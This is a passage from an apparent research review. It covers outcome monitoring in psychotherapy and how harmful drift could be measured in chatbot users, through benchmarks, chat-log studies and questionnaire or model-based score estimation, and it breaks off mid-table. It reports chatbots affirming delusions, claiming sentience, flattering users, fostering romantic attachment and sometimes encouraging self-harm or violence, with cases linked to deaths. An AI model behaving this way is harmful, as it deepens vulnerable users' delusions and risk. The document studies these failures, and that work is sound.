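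Shimokawa and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback more directly within three trials. Flagged patients whose therapists had the tools ended about 3.6 OQ-45 points better off than those whose therapists had only the scores and alerts, an effect size of 0.16. More of them improved, but the difference in deterioration was not statistically significant. In the 2021 analysis, too, the tools did no better than recovery curves at preventing deterioration. The tools may therefore be more useful for restarting progress in a stalled treatment than for stopping a decline.

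### Alerts that therapists do not use

In many trials, researchers delivered reports without checking what therapists did with them. A Dutch trial from 2012, which de Jong and colleagues describe, did check. Only half of the therapists actively used the reports, and feedback helped only the patients of those who did. Therapists who use such reports may differ from their colleagues in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that using the reports caused the benefit. In another trial, with young people at two American sites, feedback had no effect at the site that failed to put the system into practice.

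Therapists' enthusiasm can have the opposite effect. A Norwegian trial stood out in the Cochrane review for its positive results. Only a quarter of the therapists at its clinics had agreed to take part, and three quarters of the patients attended the clinic where the project's leader worked. Kendrick and colleagues think the therapists who took part were probably volunteers who already believed in monitoring. The result may be a poor guide to what happens when an employer introduces the same system for everyone.

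Training therapists to use the system appears to affect whether feedback reduces deterioration. In the 18 studies that provided training, the odds of deterioration were 1.28 times as high without feedback as with it. In the 8 studies that did not, the odds were 0.81 times as high without feedback, so deterioration was more common with it, although that result was compatible with no effect. Training made no clear difference to average symptoms. Perhaps untrained therapists can use the scores well enough when therapy is going well but do not know how to respond when a patient is getting worse.

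*Using feedback from patient reported outcome measures*, a review that sorted earlier studies by how they delivered feedback, gives some support to this emphasis on procedure. Of the 11 studies with a formal, structured feedback process, nine found some significant benefit and two found partial benefits.

More recent research has also looked at whether therapists follow the advice they receive. *Routine outcome monitoring and clinical feedback in psychotherapy* (McAleavey, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial of the Trier Treatment Navigator with 538 patients. Before therapy starts, the program recommends either a problem-solving strategy or one that works on motivation. Patients whose therapists followed the recommendation for the first ten sessions did better by about 0.3 standard deviations. Therapists' attitude to the feedback and their confidence in using it also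 predicted patients' outcomes.

McAleavey and colleagues conclude that clinics have to train and support their therapists, not just hand out questionnaires in a waiting room. They still judge that monitoring helps on average, but warn that many studies were small or of low quality and that later findings could change this conclusion considerably.

### Trials in which feedback did nothing or did harm

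The clearest warning comes from *Feedback-informed treatment in emergency psychiatry* (Van Oenen, Schipper and colleagues, 2016), a randomised trial of 370 patients who came to a psychiatric emergency service in Amsterdam in a crisis, for example because of a suicide risk or a sudden loss of social support. Patients in the feedback group completed the Outcome Rating Scale before each session and discussed the score with their therapist. If scores did not improve in the first few sessions, the therapist had to consult a colleague and consider other treatments. Patients in the other group filled in the scale only every six weeks, and neither they nor their therapists saw the result.

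After six weeks, the feedback group had improved less than the other group on a separate symptom questionnaire (an average of 0.31 versus 0.56 standard deviations). About 69% of patients with feedback had not meaningfully improved, compared with 49% of the others. The groups did not differ significantly at twelve weeks, which the researchers had chosen in advance as the main test.

The six-week result is somewhat uncertain because about a third of the patients did not complete the form at that point, though two other ways of handling the missing scores led to the same conclusion. Feedback therefore seems to have slowed recovery temporarily without changing patients' final outcomes.

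Van Oenen and colleagues suggest that people in a crisis are less able to reflect on their situation and want someone else to find a way out. Asking them every week to rate how badly their lives were going may have demoralised them. They also note that patients without feedback did unusually well, which left less room for feedback to improve outcomes.

The slower improvement at six weeks appeared only on the two questionnaires that patients and therapists did not discuss, and not on the Outcome Rating Scale, the feedback scale. The researchers would have missed it if they had measured the outcome with that scale alone, as many earlier studies did.

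Errázuriz and Zilcha-Mano (2018), in *In Psychotherapy With Severe Patients Discouraging News May Be Worse Than No News*, tested whether cheaper forms of feedback could replace Lambert's system. They randomly assigned 547 outpatients in Chile to five conditions, one of them without feedback. They conclude that feedback may be ineffective or even harmful when therapists receive no tools for improving the treatment. The risk, in their view, is greatest with severely ill patients, whose therapists receive mostly discouraging news. This fits the result for scores alone in the 2021 analysis and adds the possibility that repeated bad news can worsen outcomes.

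*The effect of process and outcome feedback in highly distressed outpatients* describes a trial in which therapists at a public mental health centre in Israel received weekly feedback reports. The feedback had no significant effect on symptoms or wellbeing, though patients' relationships with their therapists improved more than in the comparison group. The researchers could analyse only 123 of the 197 randomised patients, so they could easily have missed a small benefit.

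In the 2021 analysis, the average effect was 0.21 in the mildest settings, such as student counselling, and 0.06 in the most severe. The difference was not statistically significant and did not appear among patients who were not on track. Even so, the trials in Amsterdam, Chile and Israel are reason to doubt that a system tested on students will work for people in a crisis.

Few trials looked for serious harm. Of the 17 in the Cochrane review, only one collected information on thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and it did not report the results separately for patients with and without feedback. The trials therefore cannot show whether alerts prevent suicide or self-harm, or whether repeated questioning and bad news contribute to them.

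## What harmful drift means across chatbot conversations

Harmful drift is a gradual decline in a user that the chatbot conversations contribute to. This excludes harm from a single dangerous answer, such as wrong advice about a medicine. It also excludes the decline of a user who becomes depressed after losing a job and uses a chatbot only for recipes. Showing that the conversations contributed is much harder than showing that the user declined.

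Many of the people affected may not have been looking for help. Emotional support or mental health appeared as a reason for using the chatbot in only 34 of the 185 reports used in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026). Some of the other reports may not have included a reason, but a monitor limited to users who seek support would probably miss many cases.

The publicly reported cases include deaths. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin et al., 2026) cites a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT. In another case, a 56-year-old man killed his mother and himself that August, after months in which the chatbot appeared to validate his paranoid beliefs about her. The boy had sent more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. Depression questionnaires cover those subjects but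 not paranoid beliefs.

### Three things that can change

The word "drift" can refer to a change in the user's state, in the chatbot's behaviour or in the pattern of use. The user's state includes mood, beliefs and ability to cope. The chatbot's behaviour includes how readily it agrees, flatters or challenges. The pattern of use covers hours spent, sleep lost and people no longer seen. Each can worsen while the other two stay the same, as three invented cases show:

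- **User's state:** A man uses a chatbot for ten minutes a day to fix spreadsheets. His marriage ends, and over two months he becomes depressed. The answers are as useful as before, and he spends no more time on them.
- **Chatbot's behaviour:** A woman is writing a fantasy novel with a chatbot in one very long conversation. After several hundred messages, the replies begin to call her a chosen prophet and to describe the chatbot as conscious. She finds this funny, deletes the passages and goes to bed.
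- **Pattern of use:** A student revises with a chatbot until three every morning for two weeks and stops meeting her friends. The explanations are accurate, she stays cheerful, and she returns to her usual hours after her last exam.

None of the three is harmful drift. The spreadsheet user's state got worse, but the chatbot did not contribute to it. The novelist and the student were not harmed, although the same changes could cause harm, or be an early sign of it, in someone else.

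Routine outcome monitoring in psychotherapy measures only the patient's state. Clinics can manage with that because the amount of contact and the therapist's behavior stay fairly steady. Appointments limit most patients to about an hour a week, and therapists have training and supervisors. A chatbot is available all night, and its replies can change as a conversation gets longer or when the company replaces the model. A chatbot monitor would therefore also have to measure how much a person uses the chatbot and how the chatbot behaves.

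### Assessing the whole course of a conversation

Most safety tests of chatbots judge a single reply or the end of a short script. A tester might send a message that hints at suicide and check whether the answer offers help. OpenAI acknowledges in OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) that most evaluations in this area have focused on emergencies. Morrin compares this to an alcohol programme that reaches people only once they have jaundice, and proposes assessing trajectories instead of end points. The proposal has four main parts:

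- **The whole dialogue as the unit.** Evaluators would judge a conversation from beginning to end. They would also check short tests against much longer exchanges, since harmful spirals often run to hundreds of messages over days or weeks.
- **Turn-by-turn reporting.** Results would show when a chatbot first confirmed a delusion or helped with a harmful plan, how this developed, and whether its safety interventions continued. One possible measure is the number of turns before the first high-risk cue.
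- **Outcomes measured in people.** After a short conversation, participants would report how certain they felt, whether they would consider evidence against their view, how agitated they were and how strongly they wanted to continue. Researchers would then follow their sleep and behaviour.
- **Linkage to health records.** Clinicians would report suspected cases, and patients could agree to donate their transcripts. Researchers would link these to hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm.

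The last two parts are included because a transcript doesn't reliably show a person's state. Two users can write similar messages while one is calm and the other is highly agitated. Morrin adds that psychiatrists' highest-risk patients are sometimes those who say the least, while someone with bizarre and disorganised thoughts may pose no danger. Linked records could also help show how often harm occurs, which individual news stories cannot.

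This research agenda would not by itself produce an alert about a particular user. Its closest equivalent in therapy is the archive of past patients' records that a clinic needs to draw an expected recovery curve. No such archive exists for chatbot users, and most measurements so far have been of chatbots rather than their users.

### What simulated conversations show

Psychosis-bench, a test from *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025), follows this approach with 16 scripted conversations. Each has 12 user messages in four phases. The user starts with everyday worries or loneliness, then voices some odd ideas, then becomes convinced of them and withdraws from other people, and finally plans to act on them. Half of the scripts state the beliefs and plans openly, and the other half disguise them as harmless requests.

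The researchers ran the scripts on eight models: GPT-4o, o4-mini, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick. Another language model scored each reply from 0 (challenged the delusion) to 2 (agreed with the delusion or added to it). The average was 0.91. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best score (0.26) and Gemini 2.5 Flash the worst (1.34). In the last two phases, only 37% of replies suggested professional or other support, and in 51 of the 128 conversations none did.

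All the main scores were worse when the script disguised the danger. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the company Mpathic's tests of six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than ambiguous cases.

The simulated user in psychosis-bench gets worse no matter what the chatbot replies, so the test shows how chatbots respond to a decline but not whether they contribute to one. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents SIM-VAIL, in which a language model plays the user and adapts to each reply. SIM-VAIL simulates five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) and combines each with six aims, such as getting a belief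 confirmed or relying on the chatbot emotionally. The study ran each of the 30 resulting profiles three times with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. The median conversation lasted eight turns and none lasted more than ten, counting one user message and one reply as a turn.

A judge model rated each reply from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). Ratings rose with turn number, most steeply for simulated users with mania or psychosis. The researchers then sorted the conversations into four groups by the shape of their scores:

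- low risk throughout
- gradual escalation
- early escalation, in which concern appeared after the first turn and stayed high
- recovery, in which concern rose and then fell

K-means clustering sorts data into as many groups as the researchers request, so the number four is partly their choice. Some of the rise with turn number may also come from the simulated user, which was instructed to provoke a failure and may have pushed harder as the conversation went on.

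One experiment suggests that a chatbot's earlier replies also influence how concerning its later ones are. Weilnhammer and colleagues found the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation, replaced it with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's next replies were less concerning than in an unedited copy of the conversation, and the difference was still detectable five turns later. This result does not show an effect on people.

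The judge's ratings agreed moderately with those of 27 clinicians (a correlation of 0.49), slightly better than the clinicians agreed with one another (0.41). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average concern rating and Grok 4 the highest. The other models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1. Newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. One of the lead researchers works for Microsoft AI, which paid for the clinicians' ratings and makes Copilot, a chatbot the study did not test.

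A test of ten or twelve turns can still give the wrong impression of a model. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models with the same 30 messages, sent one a day, from a simulated user moving gradually towards psychosis. Four trained psychology students rated how far each reply treated the situation as a possible mental health problem. The three Claude 4.5 models began to treat it as one within six days. Claude Sonnet 4, the best model on psychosis-bench, did not do so at any point in the 30 days, and neither did DeepSeek-V3 or the two Gemini 2.5 models.

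The two tests used different scripts and scoring, and Sterna and colleagues ran only one conversation per model, so the contrast for Claude Sonnet 4 could be partly chance. But a slow decline gives a chatbot fewer obvious cues than a script that reaches a dangerous plan by its tenth message.

A model could also recognise a problem without responding usefully. By day 21, GPT-5.1 Instant was consistently treating the user's experiences as a clinical problem, but it still offered itself as a source of support and never suggested taking a break from the chatbot. The Claude 4.5 models suggested a break on 23 to 28 of the 30 days.

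### What real conversations show

Simulated users cannot experience worsening mood or lost sleep. The most detailed evidence from real users comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). The study used the logs of 19 people, many from a support group, whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. The logs held 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the model was known, it was mostly GPT-4o.

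A language model checked every message against a list of 28 behaviours, and people checked a sample of its labels. About 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking, and the chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages. Nine of the 19 logs included invented scientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel. The labels matched the majority of human raters only 78% of the time, so they are imprecise.

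The team also examined how the chatbot responded to messages about self-harm and violence. After the 69 messages that expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in about 10%. After the 82 messages that expressed violent thoughts, it discouraged violence in 17% of cases and encouraged it in a third. One passage of the paper also gives 17% as the rate of encouragement, probably by mistake.

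Conversations continued on average more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. Romantic talk may have kept people in the conversation, or people who were already deeply involved may have been more likely to start such talk.

The logs average about 250 conversations and 20,000 messages per person, but the median conversation has 14 messages. Ten or twelve turns may therefore be a reasonable length for testing one conversation, but they are a tiny fraction of these users' chat histories. Psychosis-bench and SIM-VAIL do not track a user from one conversation to the next.

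In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) further analyzed nearly the same logs to examine how delusional content persists. Their statistical model assumes that each delusional message makes later ones more likely and that this influence fades with every turn. They separately estimated the user's influence on the chatbot, the chatbot's influence on the user, and the influence of each on its own later messages.

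A user's delusional message had the strongest immediate effect on the chatbot, but that effect halved in less than one turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker and faded more slowly. The chatbot's effect on its own later messages had a half-life of about 2.5 turns. Over whole conversations, this was the largest of the four effects, and on average it roughly tripled the odds of another delusional message. Once delusional content had entered a conversation, the chatbot helped keep it there by staying consistent with what it had already written.

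The statistical model fitted the logs significantly worse when it left out the chatbot's influence on the user. The chatbot's messages therefore helped to predict the user's later messages, but this does not show that they caused them. Mehta and colleagues also point out that their labels describe the content of messages, not the user's beliefs or level of distress. They consider the method unsuitable for diagnosis or population screening.

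Neither study of the logs includes diagnoses or health outcomes. The researchers selected people who had suffered harm and whose logs showed delusions, so the results cannot be used to estimate how common such spirals are or to identify which patterns distinguish them from harmless conversations.

### Whether newer models do better

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 589 excerpts from real conversations, each up to 20 messages long, taken from the logs of 18 users. The researchers gave a model the conversation up to one of the user's messages, scored its reply, then returned to the original conversation for the next test. The table shows how often four kinds of behaviour appeared.

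| Behaviour | Original replies | GPT-4o, tested again | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional content, including claims to be sentient | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Flattery and excessive agreement | 62.2% | 35.5% | About 21% |
| Romantic or close personal attachment | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Help with self-harm or violence | 11.7% | 6.7% | Under 1% |

GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies but did much better when tested again. This is probably mainly because the researchers had picked excerpts with harmful replies, and a second attempt at the same reply is often less extreme. It is therefore fairer to compare GPT-5.4 with the middle column, and the improvement is still large.

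Progress has been uneven across companies and behaviours. Grok 4.20 produced delusional content in about 70% of its replies. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed attachment about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (27.0% versus 13.6%). The evaluation also covered Gemini 3.1 and Qwen3.5.

In DelusionEval, longer conversation histories made several chatbot behaviours worse. With 350 earlier messages from the same conversation added, chatbots failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts in 41.1% of cases, up from 30.0%. Each additional 100 messages raised expressions of attachment by about 6 percentage points and delusional content by about 4, but had no clear effect on flattery. DelusionEval does not test memory that carries over between conversations, so the effect of months of use could be larger or smaller.

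In August 2026, the AI evaluation organisation Transluce published the most recent tests, which covered 77 versions of models released between May 2024 and July 2026 and simulated more than 50,000 conversations of about 20 messages each. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2 to 36% of conversations, compared with 69 to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The results from 2025 are therefore a poor guide to how current models behave. None of these tests can establish whether users are better off, because they score only the chatbot's replies.

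### When a user gets worse but feels better

The questionnaires therapists use are the obvious starting point for measuring changes in the user. The OQ-45 and PHQ-9 mainly measure distress and functioning, and most patients who decline report more distress. When the decline involves delusions or dependence, however, the score can fall as the person gets worse.

Suppose a lonely man scores 13 on the PHQ-9. Over six weeks of nightly conversations with a chatbot, he comes to believe that the two of them have discovered a new law of physics. He feels excited, important and less alone, and his score falls to 4. The 9-point drop exceeds the 6-point threshold in NHS Talking Therapies, so a monitoring system would record a reliable improvement. Meanwhile, he has stopped seeing the friends who doubted the discovery and is about to leave his job to work on it.

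The wording of the PHQ-9 adds to the problem because respondents rate how often symptoms such as poor sleep have bothered them. Someone who is too excited to sleep more than three hours a night may truthfully answer "not at all".

Delusional ideas are fairly common in the general population. Mehta and colleagues, citing earlier research on the Peters Delusions Inventory, a questionnaire about such ideas, explain that those needing clinical attention are distinguished more by how preoccupied, convinced and distressed the person is than by whether the person holds the belief. A distress questionnaire covers only distress, and the man in the example is not distressed.

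Dependence can be hard to detect for a similar reason. A user who asks a chatbot for reassurance every evening may feel calmer each time while becoming less able to cope without it. *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists four dimensions of dependence: using the chatbot to change one's mood, loss of control, withdrawal symptoms and negative effects on life. By that definition, the relief a user feels after a conversation can be part of the dependence.

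Ordinary questionnaires would still catch some of this harm. The OQ-45 might pick up quarrels with friends or trouble with an employer. Distress may also appear later, when the belief collapses or the money runs out, but an alert then would be too late to prevent much of the damage.

### What a chatbot monitor would have to add

The outcomes Morrin proposes and the less visible harms described in the same article suggest five additions to a distress questionnaire. In *Technological folie à deux* (2025), Dohnány and colleagues list questions clinicians can ask patients who use chatbots, such as whether they talk to friends and family less as a result and whether the chatbot has confirmed beliefs that other people doubted. The list has no scoring system, so clinicians cannot use it to tell whether a change is larger than measurement error. Scored scales exist for all five additions, but each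 has a weakness for this purpose.

| What to measure | Coverage in the OQ-45 and PHQ-9 | An existing scale | Weakness for chatbot users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty about an unusual belief | None | Peters Delusions Inventory | Predates chatbots and covers a fixed list of beliefs |
| Openness to counterevidence | None | Beck Cognitive Insight Scale | Asks about thinking in general, not about a particular belief |
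| Dependence on the chatbot | None | At least seven recent scales | Few studies of each |
| Sleep | A question about poor sleep | Insomnia Severity Index | Asks about difficulty sleeping, not about staying up by choice |
| Human contact | Relationships, in the OQ-45 only | Lubben Social Network Scale | Designed for older adults |

Dependence is the only one of the five with scales written specifically about chatbots. The review *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* lists at least seven, each with only a few supporting studies. One of them, the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, has 11 questions and gave consistent results when the same people answered it twice. The reliable change formula needs that consistency, so it should be possible to calculate a threshold for this scale.

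Deciding which scores should cause concern would be harder. The eight-question scale in *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* has no clinical cut-off. According to the review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, most research on chatbot dependence measures people only once, so it shows little about how dependence normally develops. Researchers also use "dependence" to mean different things. One scale in that review separates trust in a chatbot's answers from signs of addiction such as withdrawal.

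The scales may not match users' own experience either. Young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) tended to disagree with the statements in existing scales, and their accounts of dependence did not fit measures based on time spent. Companies can easily record hours of use, but *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* notes that people with similar amounts of use can be casually enjoying a chatbot or using it as a central way to manage their emotions.

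Adding these measures would also remove one attraction of routine outcome monitoring. Patients rate their own distress on a questionnaire, and nobody has to decide what they ought to believe or how they ought to live. But certainty also rises when someone learns something true. A student who becomes surer of a correct proof and a man who becomes surer of an imaginary law of physics could give identical answers, so someone has to judge the belief itself to tell them apart. Dependence raises a similar difficulty, since a disabled user may rely on a chatbot every day and live more independently because of it.

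## Measuring a user's state by questionnaire or from the conversation

A chatbot company could get repeated scores by asking users to fill in a questionnaire or having a model estimate the scores from their messages. A questionnaire measures change more precisely, but only in people who keep answering it. An estimate takes no effort from the user, but the methods tested so far are too imprecise to show most changes in one person.

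### Asking inside the chat

The PHQ-9 seems to give much the same score when a chatbot asks the questions. *Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* (2025) tested a voice chatbot built on GPT-4o with 132 adults in the United Kingdom and China. Participants first completed the ordinary form online and then talked to HopeBot, which asked the nine questions, asked again when a reply was vague, such as "maybe sometimes?", and scored each reply from 0 to 3. The two totals were identical for 45% of participants and differed by 1.33 points on average, and HopeBot's totals did not tend to be higher or lower than the form's.

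Even so, 28% of participants fell into different severity bands on the two versions, because a one-point shift can move someone across a boundary. A monitor that sent an alert at every change of band would often react to noise. Participants may also have remembered their earlier answers, which would make the two versions agree more closely. Each person took HopeBot's version only once, so the study does not show how scores change over months of use.

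The conversations with HopeBot lasted about 25 minutes, compared with a few minutes for the ordinary form. That time included open conversation before the questions, which a company could leave out. A third of participants asked HopeBot to explain a question or the scoring, and nearly all of them found the explanation helpful. Some of those who preferred the ordinary form said the chatbot's prompts made them overthink their answers.

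*User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which Spring Health, an American mental health company, gave 125 adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression a chatbot to use for two weeks. At the start and end, participants completed surveys outside the chat that included the GAD-7 and the PHQ-8 (the PHQ-9 without its question about death or self-harm). Among those with at least mild depression, the average PHQ-8 score fell by 1.3 points, but there was no comparison group.

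The follow-up rate was 95%, but participants could earn up to $275, so it is a poor guide to how many ordinary users would respond. The study also excluded people who had recently had suicidal thoughts, had a serious mental illness or were in therapy. It collected only two scores per person, too few to trace the course of anyone's state.

### Burden and careless answers

In *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden*, people who received frequent questionnaires rated the burden much higher than people who received fewer (d = 0.83), but they did not skip significantly more of them.

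Sending questionnaires less often may raise the share that users complete. *Use of a Mobile App to Augment Psychotherapy* followed 30 patients of a community psychiatric clinic for four weeks. They completed 97% of the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 forms that the app sent every two weeks, while completion of its daily check-ins fell from 81% in the first week to 56% in the fourth. However, these patients had a clinic expecting their answers. In *Improving Mental Health and Well-Being Through the Paradym App*, only 24% of users completed the app's assessments again. In *Dynamic Indicators of Adherence and Retention in Adults* (Hamitouche, Barkat and colleagues, 2025), half the participants in two trials of depression apps answered nothing after the first day's forms.

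Another way to reduce the burden is to ask fewer questions. The app in *Real-World Engagement With a Generative AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* used a single distress question of its own. But random errors cancel out less when there are fewer answers to add up. The Spearman-Brown formula, a standard result in test theory, predicts the reliability of a shortened questionnaire:

short-form reliability = n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

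Here r is the reliability of the full questionnaire and n is the share of questions kept. If the PHQ-9 has a reliability of 0.87, keeping two of its nine questions lowers it to about 0.60. The reliable change threshold then rises from 1.0 to about 1.8 standard deviations of the score. Two well-chosen questions could be more reliable than this, since the formula treats all nine as equally good.

Repetition can also change how people answer. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* (Stone, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that asked people the same questions many times, often several times a day. In one study, the time people took to answer fell by 32% within a week. In another, the share of suspiciously fast answers rose from 3% to 8% over 49 questionnaires.

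The most troublesome effect for a monitor may be initial elevation, a tendency to report more distress the first time than later, even without real improvement. Suppose a user's true score is 10 but the first answers add up to 13. If the true score later rises to 16, the form shows a rise of 3 points instead of 6, which is below the threshold that NHS Talking Therapies uses. People may also come to understand the questions differently. In one experiment with an anxiety questionnaire, participants set a higher bar for reporting anxiety on the later questions, which would also hide deterioration. Stone and colleagues stress that such effects do not appear in every study, and they may affect a monthly questionnaire less than an hourly one.

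Other first scores are probably too low. In *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026) studied users of Ash, a mental health app made by Slingshot AI. Of 750 users sampled, 7.1% gave the same answer to all nine PHQ-9 questions. The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.8 compare each user's answers with their conversations. It judged that the conversations contradicted the overall score in 10.1% of cases, and in 33.3% of cases among users who scored 4 or less. Someone who clicks "not at all" nine times to get past the form, then answers honestly a month later, will appear to have deteriorated rapidly.

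### What users expect an answer to lead to

People's answers to a questionnaire can depend on who they think will read it and what they think will happen next. A therapy patient usually knows the reader and roughly what will follow, but a chatbot user may not know whether anyone will read the answers, or whether a high score will lead to a helpline number, a restricted account or a call to a relative.

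People may be frank with chatbots partly because they expect nothing to happen as a result. HopeBot's users often cited anonymity as a reason they felt comfortable expressing their feelings, although a few disliked giving sensitive information to an AI system. In the Spring Health pilot, participants generally found it easier to be honest with the chatbot than with a human therapist. An alert that brings in another person would remove some of that anonymity. Neither study tested whether people give lower answers after seeing what a high answer triggers.

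The PHQ-9's question about death or self-harm makes this problem acute. Of the Ash users who completed the PHQ-9, 60.6% scored above zero on that question. A chatbot that sent a crisis message after every such answer would interrupt most of these users, and some would probably learn to answer "not at all". Using the PHQ-8, which omits the question, avoids the interruption but also loses an answer that therapists should check separately from the total under NHS guidance.

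### Estimating the score from the conversation

A score computed from the conversation spares users from filling in a form and is available whenever they have written enough. The Ash study is the largest test so far of such scores on conversations with a mental health chatbot. All seven researchers work for Slingshot AI and hold shares in it, and neither the conversations nor the code is public.

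Tieleman and colleagues used data from 3,953 people who had completed the PHQ-9 before their first conversation and then exchanged at least 10 messages (median 80) with Ash in their first week. The researchers took Qwen 3.5 27B, an open language model, and replaced the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. They trained this model to predict each person's PHQ-9 score from the first week's messages.

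Since 82% of these users scored 10 or higher, the training data contained few low scores. The researchers therefore added 2,413 users who had not completed the form and estimated their scores with either Claude Opus 4.6 or earlier versions of their own model. They tested the final system, which averaged two models, on 422 other users with real PHQ-9 scores.

The estimates were off by 3.98 points on average, about three times the difference between HopeBot's scores and those from the self-completed form. Guessing the typical score for everyone would have been off by about 5 points. The estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the real scores. The model was good at telling apart users on either side of the cut-off of 10, with an AUC of 0.88. In 88% of pairs where one user scored 10 or more and the other scored less, it gave the higher estimate to the higher-scoring user.

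The estimates were least accurate for people with the lowest and highest scores, because the model's estimates were too close to the average. The model placed only one of the 29 test users with minimal symptoms in the minimal band, and 51 of the 127 with severe depression in the severe band. The average error was 6.4 points in the minimal group, mostly overestimates, and 5.0 points in the severe group, mostly underestimates. As a result, the estimated gap between the two groups was only about half the real gap.

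Ash users write to the app about their mood, sleep and daily life. Most people who use a general-purpose chatbot for work or homework don't, so their messages contain fewer clues about their state. Tieleman and colleagues cite studies of Facebook posts and text messages with correlations of only 0.29 to 0.39. In one, a model trained on posts by white participants had a correlation of 0.39 for that group but 0.13 for Black participants.

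A model can also learn to rely on the interviewer's or chatbot's words instead of the person's. In a widely used set of depression interviews, many models owed their accuracy to the interviewer's scripted questions. *EmoTrack* (Wu, Li and He, 2026) therefore uses only the client's words. The Ash model also reads the chatbot's replies, so it may learn from how Ash responds to distressed people. If so, an update that made Ash's replies warmer or more cautious could change a user's score even if the user's state stayed the same.

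The Ash study's main limitation for monitoring is that it produced one estimate per user and did not test whether the estimates change as a person gets better or worse. Arnaout, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health*, include among their criteria for assessment tools that a score should stay the same when the person has not changed and move when they have. Tieleman and colleagues write that their model needs testing on changes within users before anyone bases alerts on it. They also note that a 5-point change on the PHQ-9, which is close to their model's average error, usually counts as clinically meaningful.

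### How large a change the estimates could show

The published figures allow a rough calculation of how large a change would have to be. The PHQ-9 scores in the Ash study had a standard deviation of 6.37. With a correlation of 0.67, the typical error of one estimate is:

error SD = 6.37 × √(1 − 0.67²) ≈ 4.7 points

If the errors of two estimates are independent, their difference has an error SD of 4.7 × √2, or about 6.7 points. Multiplying by 1.96, as in the reliable change formula, gives a threshold of about 13 points on a scale that ends at 27. That is more than twice the 6 points NHS Talking Therapies requires. The average Ash user started at 16 and could get worse by at most 11 points, which would not count as a reliable decline.

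This is probably too pessimistic, because the two errors are unlikely to be independent. Someone who always writes gloomily may get too high an estimate both times, and subtracting one estimate from the other removes that part of the error. The threshold falls as the correlation between the two errors rises.

| Correlation between the two errors | Error SD of the change | Smallest reliable change |
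|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7 points | 13.1 points |
| 0.3 | 5.6 points | 11.0 points |
| 0.5 | 4.7 points | 9.3 points |
| 0.8 | 3.0 points | 5.9 points |

The correlation would have to be about 0.8 to match the NHS threshold. The Ash study cannot show the actual correlation, because calculating it would require at least two estimates and two questionnaires from the same people.

A lower threshold can also be misleading. The pull towards the average is a shared error, because a user who remains severely depressed gets an estimate about 5 points too low each time, and the two errors cancel when one estimate is subtracted from the other. But the same pull makes real changes look smaller. If it halves changes within a person, as it roughly halved the gap between the minimal and severe groups, a real rise of 18 points would move the estimate by 9. Only a test on people whose scores change can show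 how well a method tracks those changes.

### A test on simulated clients

Because researchers rarely have access to real counselling transcripts with a depression score for every session, Li, He and Wu (2026) simulated 7,749 five-session courses of counselling in *LONGCOUNSEL-8*. They set the client's PHQ-8 score (0 to 24) before each session, so the true size of every change is known.

Li and colleagues based their simulated clients on real data. The clients' backgrounds come from published counselling cases, their rises and falls in depression from a study that measured people every three months, and their combinations of symptoms from answers to an American health survey. One language model played the client and another the counsellor, for 20 exchanges per session. The client model received descriptions of how its symptoms showed in daily life, but no scores or questionnaire wording.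 The researchers created three sets of conversations this way, using Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.4-mini.

The study tested five existing methods in nine configurations. AIDA has a language model rate 23 features of a transcript, such as signs of low mood, and calculates a score from the ratings. LMIQ has a language model answer questionnaires about the client. The other three methods train a smaller text model on transcripts with known scores. The table shows some of the results for 738 courses from the Qwen set. A large change means a change of at least 5 points from one session to the next.

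| Method | Average error, one session | Average error, change between sessions | Large changes with the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDA | 3.22 | 3.22 | 76% |
| AIDA, also reading earlier sessions | 3.25 | 2.83 | 64% |
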